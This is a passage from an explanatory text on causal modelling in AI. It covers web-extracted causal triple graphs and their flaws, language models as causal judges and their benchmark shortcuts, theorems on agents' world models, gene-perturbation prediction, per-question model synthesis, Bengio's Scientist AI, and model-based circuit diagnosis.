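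A later system, *Csql* (Mahadevan, 2026), turns such triples into a database that people can search with ordinary queries. It extracted 501 concepts but only 65 relations from a newspaper article about how human ancestors began to walk upright. Since 65 relations can involve at most 130 concepts, at least 371 concepts had no relations.

CSQL can also import claims that others have collected. One import contained 265,656 claims from 45,319 economics papers. After the program merged phrases that differed only in details such as capitals and punctuation, 260,777 distinct relations remained, so papers almost never made the same claim in matching words. The best-supported cause of inflation was "monetary policy", with 15 papers, while "monetary policy shocks" had a separate entry with eight. An economist might want to keep these apart, because a shock is an unexpected change in policy, or combine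 them to pool the evidence. The right choice depends on the question being studied, so the program can't make it by comparing spelling.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to extract the *Causals* graph from news reports. Their program first looks for an exact match for each name, then for names with a similar meaning, and a language model decides the ambiguous cases. The first release, dated October 2026, has 369,184 nodes and 1,272,418 edges, but 55% of the edges record only that a report mentions something. Just 15,707 edges, or 1.2%, are explicit causal claims, and Lin and colleagues have no estimate of how many of those are correct.

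| Graph | Variables | Causal relations | Relations per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauseNet, all | 12,186,310 | 11,609,890 | 0.95 |
| CauseNet, strict | 80,223 | 197,806 | 2.47 |
| DEMOCRITUS, nine domains | 54,514 | 57,390 | 1.05 |
| DEMOCRITUS, biology | 36,720 | 21,621 | 0.59 |
| CSQL, economics papers | 295,459 | 260,777 | 0.88 |
| Causals, causal claims only | 18,418 | 15,707 | 0.85 |

A low ratio of arrows to variables isn't always a fault, since the hand-built ALARM network has a ratio of only 1.24. But connecting n variables takes at least n − 1 arrows, so a large graph with a ratio clearly below 1 must consist of separate pieces. In Causals, the largest piece contains a quarter of the variables that appear in causal claims.

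### Three true triples and a false conclusion

Better merging would connect these graphs, but it would not make them causal models. Heindorf and colleagues list some of the best-supported chains in CauseNet, which no single web page need have claimed as a whole. One of them is:

lightning → fire → damage → cancer

Lightning starts fires, fires damage buildings, and damage to DNA causes cancer. Each claim is reasonable, but linking them through the word "damage" implies that lightning rods help to prevent cancer. The word probably means different things in the second and third triples. Among the relations from web pages, 28,301 arrows lead into "damage" and 3,890 lead out of it, so about 110 million two-step chains pass through the word. Merging fewer terms would avoid some of these false links, but merging too few splits the price of gold into three variables.

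A chain can also fail when every term has a single meaning. Consider three more triples:

- (fire, causes, alarm)
- (alarm, causes, evacuation)
- (evacuation, causes, survival)

Following the arrows from start to finish suggests that fires save lives. The obvious repair is to add a fourth triple, (fire, causes, death), but then fire has two effects on survival that pull in opposite directions, and the triples don't show which is larger. The answer depends on the mechanism for survival. Here is one with invented numbers:

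| | People stay | People leave |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 100% survive | 100% survive |
| Fire | 50% survive | 99% survive |

If everybody leaves when the alarm rings, a fire lowers survival by only one percentage point, because the evacuation prevents almost all of the harm. If the alarm is broken and everybody stays, a fire lowers survival by 50 points. Leaving the building raises survival by 49 points during a fire and has no effect at other times. A causal model with this table can predict the effect of disconnecting the alarm, but the triples alone can't.

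Extraction errors also accumulate along a chain. If 83% of the triples are correct and the errors are independent, a three-step chain is fully correct only 57% of the time. With the strict version of CauseNet, it is fully correct 88% of the time. Neither figure includes failures of meaning or mechanism.

CSQL shows how easily a query on triples can be mistaken for an intervention. To simulate an intervention on a concept, it deletes the arrows that lead *out of* the concept and reports which effects disappear from the results. A true intervention deletes the arrows that lead *in*. If someone could lower the air pressure in the barometer example, storms would become more likely, but CSQL's operation would delete the arrow from pressure to storm. This deletion is still a reasonable way to find which claims in a collection depend on one cause, and Mahadevan lists explicit intervention among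 the operations that the database doesn't yet have.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their graph has no effect equations and no complete rules for passing an effect along. They point out that trouble at a supplier reduces a buyer's output only if the buyer needs that input, has too little in stock and can't find a substitute. To predict the direction of market prices, they had to add separate rules with conditions of this kind.

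For 21 assets between May and November 2026, the system made a prediction in about a third of the possible cases and was right 58% of the time. Always predicting a rise would have been right in 50% of the same cases. This is weak evidence for the graph, because Lin and colleagues compared settings on the same period they used for scoring. They also didn't use the graph as it stood on each date, so it could include relationships reported later.

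### What people write and what they leave out

A collection of triples also reflects what people choose to write about. Writers rarely state the obvious. Heindorf and colleagues found no mention in Wikipedia's article on free fall that gravity causes objects to fall. News reports cover events that seem newsworthy, and causal claims on the web are mostly about illness, accidents and other bad outcomes. More than 80% of the causal relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts, were causes of people's deaths.

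Heindorf and colleagues also compared CauseNet with 2,169 questions of the form "can A cause B?" that people had typed into a search engine and for which crowd workers had found answers. The results can be set out as follows:

| | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauseNet has the relation | 487 | 53 | 90% |
| CauseNet lacks the relation | 1,342 | 287 | 82% |

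If CauseNet contains a causal relation, that is modest evidence that the relation is real, since the answer to 84% of all the questions was yes. A relation's absence from CauseNet is almost no evidence against it, so it doesn't justify leaving an arrow out of a causal graph.

Collections often leave out conditions as well. CauseNet records causal relations without saying when they hold. Databases such as Wikidata link named things instead of phrases, so, as Heindorf and colleagues point out, they can link "artery" to "stroke" but can't express that the artery must be blocked. ATOMIC 2020 has 106,658 triples about what might prevent an event, such as an allergy to cats preventing someone from adopting one. This helps with common obstacles, but such a list can always be extended, like the conditions for crossing a river in McCarthy's rowboat.

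Sources also contradict each other, and software may not detect it. Heindorf and colleagues excluded sentences with common negations such as "not", but a sentence about scientists who *doubt* that humans cause global warming still matches a pattern for a causal claim. CSQL gives each relation a controversy score, which is the weight of the less common direction divided by the total weight of both. If three equally weighted claims have inflation rising and one has it falling, the score is 0.25. The score doesn't show why the sources disagree. One side may be wrong, or both may be right about different countries. Mahadevan had not yet included whether each effect was positive or negative in the economics import, so the score couldn't detect any disagreement there.

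Counting how often a causal claim appears doesn't establish that it is true, because many reports may repeat one original source. The problem is worse when one language model writes every statement, because five hundred versions of a claim may all come from the same mistake in its training text.

### Language models as judges of direction

Researchers can avoid the merging problem by choosing the variables themselves and asking a language model only which variable in each pair causes the other. This could settle causal directions that observational data leave open. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested this approach on the Tübingen pairs, a public set of real paired measurements such as altitude and temperature. The language models did better than methods that don't use language models (Susanti and Färber, 2025, *Paths to Causality*).

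The answers may have been in the models' training data. Kıcıman's team tested this by giving models the first part of each row in the data set's table and asking for the rest. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 filled in 61% of the missing cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without error. The survey concludes that memorisation had little influence on the models' reasoning, since their accuracy on the task was much higher than their recall of the table. But the test measures only recall of one table, and the same facts, such as that it gets colder at higher altitudes, may appear many times elsewhere in the training data.

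Two years later, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), including Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, tested GPT-4 on whole graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave it the names and variables of well-known benchmark networks, but not the arrows. GPT-4 reproduced every arrow of three small networks. On larger networks such as ALARM, its F1 scores were between 0.36 and 0.49, where 1 is a perfect graph.

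The team took four causal graphs from studies published after the models' training data ended. One, about Alzheimer's disease, has 11 variables and 19 arrows, each drawn by at least two of five experts. The recall test gave scores at or near zero for the arrows of these graphs. A method that builds a graph by questioning a language model scored 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark of similar size. The models were therefore of some use on unfamiliar graphs, but much less than the old benchmarks had suggested. The Alzheimer's score rose to 0.67 when the team added data, using the model's graph as a starting point for the PC algorithm.

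These results come from older models, and newer ones may do better. But the four graphs are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a fair test would need new graphs each time. The experts also disagreed considerably about the Alzheimer's graph, so a score of 1 on it would mean matching a particular compromise between them.

Seeing a sentence in training isn't always enough for a model to memorise it, either. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared causal relations that had appeared in a training collection with others that had not, and found that exposure alone gave no benefit. Other research suggests that a model needs a hundred or more repetitions to memorise something reliably. Famous benchmarks have probably appeared that often, unlike a finding in a single specialised article. This is a problem for researchers who hope to use language models at the frontier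 of a science, where most relations have appeared in print only a few times.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that most studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so a model that recalls known causal relations can still save scientists work. However, the model must also recognise pairs with no causal relation, which make up the vast majority in a large graph. *ACCESS* (2025), a test with 1,494 causal relations between everyday events, includes 1,000 randomly generated unrelated pairs for this reason.

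A language model that judges single pairs of variables accurately can still build a poor large graph when few pairs have an arrow. In the MUNIN network, for example, only 1,397 of the 541,320 pairs have one. If a model judged each pair correctly 99% of the time, it would find about 1,383 of the true arrows but also add about 5,400 false ones, so roughly four out of five arrows in its graph would be wrong.

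Susanti and Färber describe judgements from variable names alone as unstable, and give the model extra facts from a knowledge graph. In one example, the drug raloxifene is connected to the skin cancer melanoma by 32 paths with one step in between and 1,031 paths with two. A ranking program chooses the most informative paths. One runs from the drug to a gene whose activity it increases, and from the gene to melanoma, which suggests that melanoma may be a side effect. Giving the model such paths raised F1 scores by up to 44 points on a 100-point scale. But such a path is another chain of triples, and its second step is only an association. The ranking program learned which paths lead a model to answers people had already given, so it may be less useful for questions nobody has answered.

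### The cost of checking

Language models have made causal statements very easy to produce, but checking them still takes about as much work as before. If an expert spent five minutes on each of DEMOCRITUS's 57,390 relations, the review would take almost 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, and would show only which relations seemed plausible.

When an AI system writes a long mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the system. No program can check a triple such as (monetary policy, influences, inflation) in this way, because its truth depends on how economies behave. Testing it requires an experiment or data in which other causes of inflation are accounted for.

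Experiments are also becoming cheaper in some fields. A single study that reduces the activity of hundreds of genes could test many claims of the form "gene A raises the activity of gene B". A central bank can't run hundreds of monetary policies side by side, so the 15 papers that link monetary policy to inflation had to rely on the policies that governments and banks had chosen.

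## Trained models that hold no written causal graph

The language models that write causal triples can also answer causal questions without building a graph. If asked whether a red box is still red after someone moves it to the garden, a language model answers correctly, although nobody gave it a frame axiom. A trained network's knowledge of causes is an *implicit model*. It is stored in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read those numbers as statements about boxes and paint.

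### Why trained networks took over broad subjects

Training a language model doesn't require anyone to choose the variables, the step at which many explicit models got stuck. The model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so nobody has to decide whether "higher gold prices" and "price of gold rises" are the same variable. The data also already exist, since people wrote the text for other reasons.

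A trained network also gives some answer to almost any question. QMR-DT cannot use a symptom outside its list of findings, but a language model usually can, because related words appeared somewhere in its training text. However, the language model's wrong answers often look just like its right ones, and nobody can find the faulty rule and correct it.

Finally, trained networks keep getting better as people spend more computing power on them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial, error and reward), made this the centre of a general argument about AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons roughly as follows:

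1. Computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing power.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge tends to get in the way of using more computing power.
4. In the long run, therefore, search and learning win.

His evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed features.

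Hand-built causal knowledge fits the third premise well. Faster computers did little to help people write Cyc's axioms. They also do little for exact calculation in causal networks, because with yes/no variables a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle a treewidth only about ten higher. Sutton also advises against building in simple theories of space, objects or other agents, since the world's complexity is endless. Hayes's naive physics and Cyc's microtheories were attempts to build in such theories.

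The examples from games carry over less well. A chess program can try out any move in memory because its programmers gave it the rules, which are a complete explicit model of what each move does. Nobody has such rules for an economy or a human body, so a program can't run new experiments on them by computing more. Even unlimited observation usually doesn't settle what an intervention would do, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved. Training on text partly makes up for this, because people also write down the results of experiments. A network trained on medical journals learns from thousands of trials.

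Sutton's argument is also limited to performance. An engineer may prefer a less accurate model that a colleague can check line by line.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. Two theorems from Google DeepMind limit that idea.

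In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff depending on its environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its values or adding noise, and tells the agent what changed but gives it no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the full causal graph, with all the probabilities, for every variable that matters to the payoff.

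The proof works by offering the agent gambles and watching where it changes its mind. Suppose a skipper earns 10 by sailing in fair weather, loses 10 by sailing in a storm and gets nothing for staying in port. An observer wants to know whether pushing a barometer's needle down causes storms. The observer sets up a gamble in which, with probability q, somebody pushes the needle down and the weather takes its course, and otherwise a storm is certain. The skipper knows q and has to decide before seeing anything. If s is the chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle, then

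expected earnings from sailing = q × (10 − 20s) − (1 − q) × 10

This is zero when q = 1 / (2 × (1 − s)). A good skipper sails when q is above that point and stays in port when q is below it. If the skipper switches at about q = 0.725, then s must be 0.31, which is the value in the correct graph. The observer can then repeat the procedure with the needle held up. If the skipper switches at the same point, the needle has no effect on storms.

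A skipper who wrongly thought the needle controlled the weather would put s at 0.72 and stay in port even at q = 1, giving up an average profit of 3.8 per trip. Good decisions in all these situations require the right graph.

The general proof does this for each variable, holding the others fixed at every combination of their values. For 20 yes/no variables, a direct version needs 20 × 2¹⁹ switching points, about 10 million. The observer must also know the variables and the payoffs beforehand, so the method doesn't help choose the variables.

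Richens and Everitt also allowed for imperfect agents. If the agent's payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem has rare exceptions in which a variable's influence on the average payoff happens to vanish, like the exercise and appetite effects that cancel exactly. A stricter condition is that the decision must not affect the environment, which holds for a skipper and the weather but not for a robot moving furniture. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* later relaxed this condition.

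The theorem implies that if the training data don't determine which way a causal arrow runs, no amount of computing power will be enough to train an agent on them that adapts to every change, because such an agent's decisions would reveal the direction. The difficulties of causal discovery therefore apply to trained networks too, even though they aren't required to produce a causal graph.

### Agents with many goals

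In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment the same and varied the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

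Here too, the observer learns from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door with an unknown probability p. The observer gives it a goal for 100 presses that it can meet in either of two ways, by having the door open at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. If p is 0.7, a competent robot will choose "more than r" when r is below 70, the median number of openings, and "at most r" once r reaches 70. The observer can therefore infer p from the switching point. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the probability that each action leads from any state to any other.

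Richens and colleagues call this table a *world model*. Other researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators as well, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. For an agent that handles goals of up to n sub-goals and whose success rate is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in each recovered probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

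For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 10,001 sub-goals must have learned p to within about 0.022. But an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities, because it can choose the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is to work.

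Richens and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

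| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the environment | the goals |
| What the agent must have learned | a causal graph with its probabilities | what each action does in each state |
| What the observer must know | the variables and the payoffs | the states and the actions |
| Main restriction | decisions don't affect the environment | the agent sees everything and the rules never change |

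The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge. If two variables change together within a single step, an agent can pursue its goals perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only what its actions lead to.

Neither theorem yields a model that people can read. Richens and colleagues' method returns a table, which would have about 5.5 trillion entries for an environment with 20 yes/no variables and five actions. They also point out that the theorem proves the information is in the agent's behaviour, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Neither theorem applies to a particular AI system until someone has shown that the system copes with enough changes or goals.

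Direct inspection of networks gives some independent evidence. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The study shows that a network trained on sequences can contain a usable model of what produced them, but it concerns a game with 64 squares and fixed rules.

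### Testing language models on causal questions

*Corr2Cause*, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, gives a language model a list of which variables are correlated or independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. This is much like the problem that the PC algorithm solves. Seventeen language models did little better than guessing. Further training on the test's questions helped, but the improvement did not carry over well to reworded questions.

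*CLadder* covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program generates a small causal graph with probabilities, turns it into a story with a yes/no question and calculates the right answer. Some stories contradict common knowledge and others use nonsense words, so a model can't just recall the answer. The first models Jin's team tested scored slightly above 50%. By 2026, models that reason step by step before answering regularly scored above 90%.

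In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined what those high scores mean by generating 9,866 new CLadder questions. They found that many can be answered with a shortcut. In a typical question, the model is given the recovery rates of people who did and didn't take a drug and must decide whether the drug raises the chance of recovery. Comparing the two rates nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. CLadder evidently contains few cases like the blood pressure drug, where patients who took the drug did better even though it lowered survival.

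| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recent reasoning models on CLadder | often above 90% |
| Random forest, a simple statistical model, trained on surface features of CLadder questions | 87% |
| Five leading language models, with the story's background and graph deleted | 0.6 to 4.2 points lower |
| Language models with some or all of the probabilities deleted | still 11 to 21 points above guessing |
| Leading language models on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals | 48.6% to 52.2% |
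| The random forest on CounterBench | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely picked up the generator's patterns from the many public copies of CLadder. They showed that these patterns are easy to learn by training four smaller models on 16,000 examples, which raised their scores from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. In another test, they deleted one word at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2. On one question, the model went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working", although the word doesn't affect the calculation.

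Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If comparing two numbers usually gives the right answer, even a model that can use the graph would lose little accuracy without it. Deleting the graph therefore reveals more about CLadder's questions than about the models' limits. CounterBench may have a similar flaw, since a random forest reaches 79% on it using only surface features, which shouldn't happen on a sound test of reasoning. Models that can write long computer programs also do no better than chance on its short calculations, which is odd enough that the test's format or answers are worth checking. The single-word deletions are stronger evidence, though the published examples come from one kind of question and one model.

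*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every CLadder question supplies the graph and the numbers, so the model only has to do the calculation. In practice, finding the graph is usually harder.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested causal knowledge with questions about news published after the models' training data ended. All four models did much worse than on older tests. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version, and Llama 2 got about half the questions right. Chi and colleagues took this as evidence that models retrieve causal facts rather than reason to new ones. But the hard version also includes misleading false causes, so the drop may reflect difficulty as well as novelty, and all four models are now old.

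They also argue that predicting the next word can't teach causation because words in a sentence don't follow the order of causes and effects. The two orders do differ, but a network may learn about causes if that helps it predict the next word, as the Othello network learned the state of the board.

A test that needs no answer key would avoid some of these problems. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) check whether a model's counterfactual answers are consistent with each other. Discarding answers that failed improved several families of models on reasoning tasks, so the check picks up real mistakes.

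### Causal parrots

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which is now the best-known name for the sceptical view. They argued that text contains statements of causal facts, such as "smoking causes cancer", and that a model can learn which statements go together. In their view, the model then gives correct causal answers by repeating those patterns, without access to the mechanisms the sentences describe.

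A network trained on passive data could answer questions about interventions without contradicting Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem if the information about interventions came from people who wrote down their experimental results or conclusions. Later results partly fit this account. Language models did much better on famous causal graphs than on recently published ones, and the CLadder audit shows that a high score can come from the wording of the questions.

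The stronger claim, that language models can only parrot, has less support. The models still did better than chance on new graphs. Most of the negative results come from weak tests or old models, and a test that a model could pass by a shortcut doesn't show that it had no other way to pass. Richens and Everitt's theorem also counts against the claim in principle, because a system that adapted well to enough changes could not be relying on surface patterns alone. But nobody has shown that a current language model adapts that well across a broad subject.

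Parroting would be good enough for many purposes, since most people also know that smoking causes cancer because somebody told them. It becomes a problem for questions that nobody has answered in print, such as the effect of a new combination of drugs.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biology offers a test of that kind, with answers that come from experiments. Researchers have trained large networks on measurements of gene activity in single cells, hoping to predict the effects of turning a gene up or down. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such pretrained models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple predictions.

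One baseline predicts that gene activity won't change. Another predicts the effect of changing two genes together by adding their separate effects. If turning up gene A raises the activity of gene C by 2 units and turning up gene B raises it by 1, this baseline predicts a rise of 3 when both are turned up. None of the seven networks beat the baselines.

The additive baseline is hard to beat because genes mostly act separately on this scale. In one data set, researchers increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs, and examined 1,000 genes for each pair. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 combined effects, about 4%, differed detectably from the sum of the two single-gene effects, and these are the ones a biologist would most like a model to predict.

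*PerturBench* (2024) criticized an early version of the study, and similar ones, for scoring predictions only by average squared error, which may miss other useful qualities. In slides from November 2025, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze compared alternative scores and found drawbacks in each. For example, scoring only the genes that change most leaves out every gene that a model should predict to be unchanged. They also suggested predicting outcomes that matter more directly, such as whether cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

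Some developers have since added explicit knowledge to their models. Valence Labs' *TxPert* uses known biochemical relationships between genes to predict the effects of changes missing from its training data. Its developers acknowledge that earlier networks sometimes did worse than predicting the average response for every gene.

The bitter lesson has not yet held here. A likely reason is that most of the available measurements come from undisturbed cells, while the task is to predict the effects of interventions. Trained networks may well overtake the simple baselines once they have enough data from interventions.

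### Writing a small model for each question

Explicit and trained models can also be used together, because a language model is good at recalling relevant facts about almost anything and a causal model is good at combining a few facts consistently. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a system they call a *Model Synthesis Architecture*, in which a language model writes a small causal model for each question and a separate program calculates the answer.

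Their questions were about informal sports tournaments. Suppose Kay beats Val in the first match of a tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle while doing so, and they are about to meet again. How likely is Kay to win? The system goes through five steps, with the language model proposing several candidates for most of them and scoring the candidates before going on:

1. It translates the sentences into code. "Kay beat Val in match 1" and "Kay pulled a muscle in match 1" become conditions that must hold, and the question becomes a query about match 2. The code refers to things such as "beat" that have no definition yet.
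2. It writes the missing background in ordinary English. For example, athletes differ in strength, their effort varies from match to match, and a pulled muscle weakens an athlete in later matches.
3. It lists which variables depend on which. Strength, effort and injury determine how hard someone pulls, and the pulls determine the winner.
4. It turns all this into a program with a mechanism for each variable. In one of the published programs, an injured athlete pulls with 0.7 times their usual strength.
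5. A solver runs the program many times with random strengths and efforts, discards the runs that contradict the conditions, and counts the answers in the rest.

To illustrate the last step, suppose that everyone always makes the same effort and that strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In 1,000 runs, Kay beats Val in the first match about 500 times, and the solver discards the other runs. In the second match Kay pulls at 70% strength and still wins in about 350 of the 500 remaining runs, so the answer is 70%.

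Since the program is explicit, a reader can find fault with it. The published rule seems to weaken the athlete in the match where the injury happened as well as afterwards. If so, Kay beat Val while already weakened, and under these assumptions her chance of winning again becomes 100%. Someone who thinks the injury happened at the end of the match can correct one line of the program, which would not be possible with a language model's direct answer of "70%" or "100%".

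Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with those of about 80 people in each of two experiments and 20 in a third. The system's answers matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's. Llama 3.1, the language model the system uses, matched people less closely when it answered alone, whether directly or after reasoning in words. The gap between the two was largest in the third experiment, where participants added new complications such as injuries and energy drinks. A causal model written in advance could not have handled these because it would have had no variables for them.

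This measures agreement with people, and people may be wrong about tug-of-war. Llama 3.1 is also an older model that answers without extended reasoning, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better both alone and as part of the system. They noticed that some programs left out the rule, given in the English description, that a team's average speed decides a race. Others couldn't handle events that affect only later matches until the researchers supplied functions for this. The system accepts the first program that runs, so it can accept one that leaves out something important.

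The approach avoids several difficulties of large causal models. Each model is small, so its treewidth is no obstacle, and nobody has to merge it with another. The language model selects what is relevant, which is the part of the frame problem that Fodor and Dreyfus thought rules could not solve. But its choice of variables and its numbers are still guesses. The factor of 0.7 for a pulled muscle has no better source than the certainty figures that Cyc's staff made up, although it affects only one answer. Two programs written for related questions can also contradict each other, because nothing carries over between them.

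### Bengio's Scientist AI

A 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues divides the work in the same way on a larger scale. Their *Scientist AI* would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions using many theories at once, each weighted by its probability. Bengio's motive is safety, because a system trained only to explain and predict should have no goals of its own.

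The barometer shows how the weighting would work. Suppose that, after seeing all the weather records, the system gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that air pressure drives both the needle and the storms, and 0.1 to the theory that the needle drives the pressure. The first theory predicts a 0.31 chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle down, and the second predicts 0.72. The system would answer 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.35. Unlike a model that had settled on one theory, it could also report that the two predictions differ, so a researcher would know that pushing the needle would be a useful experiment.

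It is difficult to decide how probable each causal theory is. When two theories fit the weather records equally well, more records would never change their relative probabilities, which depend on prior assumptions until somebody runs an experiment. Even ten variables allow far too many causal graphs to evaluate individually, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a neural network to propose theories in proportion to their probability. People could read and test each proposed theory, but they would have to trust that the network hadn't missed a better one.

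## Engineered systems: domains whose mechanisms are known by design

Scientist AI would need a neural network to propose causal theories because nobody has a complete theory of most subjects. Electronic circuits are an exception. Their designers chose every part, know what each one does and drew the connections, so they have a causal model before the circuit is built.

A domain is closed enough for an explicit causal model when it nearly meets five conditions. Each removes an obstacle that hindered larger projects.

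| Condition | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|
| The vocabulary is fixed | disputes over the variables, such as whether "higher gold prices" and "price of gold rises" are the same thing |
| The mechanisms are known or cheap to test | invented numbers, and arrows whose direction the data can't settle |
| Few outside influences reach the domain | hidden common causes, and the endless lists of conditions in the qualification problem |
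| The graph is sparse | calculations that take too long because the treewidth is high |
| The domain changes little during the model's life | constant rewriting, as with XCON's rules |

These are matters of degree, and human design doesn't guarantee them. Engineers understand a pocket calculator much better than they understand a large website, although people built both.

### Finding the broken part in a circuit

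*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that finds broken parts by comparing a machine's behaviour with a model of its design, an approach called *model-based diagnosis*. In the paper's example circuit, multipliers M1, M2 and M3 each multiply 2 by 3, with outputs X, Y and Z. Adder A1 adds X and Y to give F, and adder A2 adds Y and Z to give G. Each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12, but the measured values are 10 for F and 12 for G.

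If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them is broken. De Kleer and Williams call a set of parts that can't all be working a *conflict*.

A second conflict is easy to miss because G has the expected value. Suppose A1, A2, M1 and M3 all work. Then M1 outputs 6, so Y must be 4 for A1 to output 10. M3 also outputs 6, so A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so at least one of these four parts is broken.

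A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. A1 and M1 are in both, so either could be the only broken part. M2 is only in the first, so it needs a partner from the second. Pairing it with A1 or M1 is unnecessary, since each of those is enough alone, which leaves A2 and M3. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, the four smallest diagnoses are:

| Broken parts | X | Y | Z | Probability |
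|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.478 |
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.478 |
| A2 and M2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | about 0.005 |
| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | about 0.005 |

Adding more broken parts to any of these diagnoses gives another possible diagnosis, so the measurements rule out only 5 of the 32 combinations of working and broken parts. Most of the narrowing comes from the probabilities, because a fault in one particular part alone is 99 times as likely as a fault in one particular pair.

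The table also shows what to measure next. A1 and M1 are the main suspects, and they predict different values for X but the same values for Y and Z. The program makes this choice by calculating a cost for each measurement. When every diagnosis predicts a value, the formula is

cost = 1 + the sum of p × ln p over the values the measurement might give

where p is the probability of each value. A measurement with a certain result costs 1 and is useless. One with two equally likely results costs 1 + 2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 0.31. Including the less likely diagnoses, the program gets 0.28 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z, so it recommends measuring X.

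In the example, X measures 6, which rules out M1 as the only broken part and raises the probability that A1 is the broken part to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a diagnosis can stop at a probability of about 0.9 when a mistake would do little harm. Stopping here would mean replacing A1, which works. The actual faults in the example are in M2, whose output is 2 too low, and A2, whose output is 2 too high, and these errors cancel at G. If the program continues, it measures Y and finds 4, which proves that M2 and at least one other part are broken. It then measures Z and finds 6, which raises the probability that A2 and M2 are the broken parts to 0.970.

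The model specifies only what each part does when it works and how often it fails. QMR-DT also needed a probability for every link from a disease to a finding. In an engineered system, the equivalent knowledge comes from the design, and nobody has to list the ways a multiplier can fail.

With 1,000 parts there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of working and broken parts. De Kleer and Williams's program keeps track of only the smallest sets of broken parts that explain the symptoms. Because one, two or three broken parts are usually enough, its work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of parts. The method assumes that parts fail independently and that a part's behaviour doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover memory circuits or loose connections that come and go. Accidental short circuits are also a problem, because they would add a causal arrow that the design doesn't contain.

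### Livingstone on Deep Space One

NASA tested this approach in space in May 1999, when an experimental program called the Remote Agent controlled part of the Deep Space One probe for several days. One component made plans, another carried them out, and a third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs using a search method adapted from de Kleer and Williams. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report the results in *Remote Agent Experiment*.

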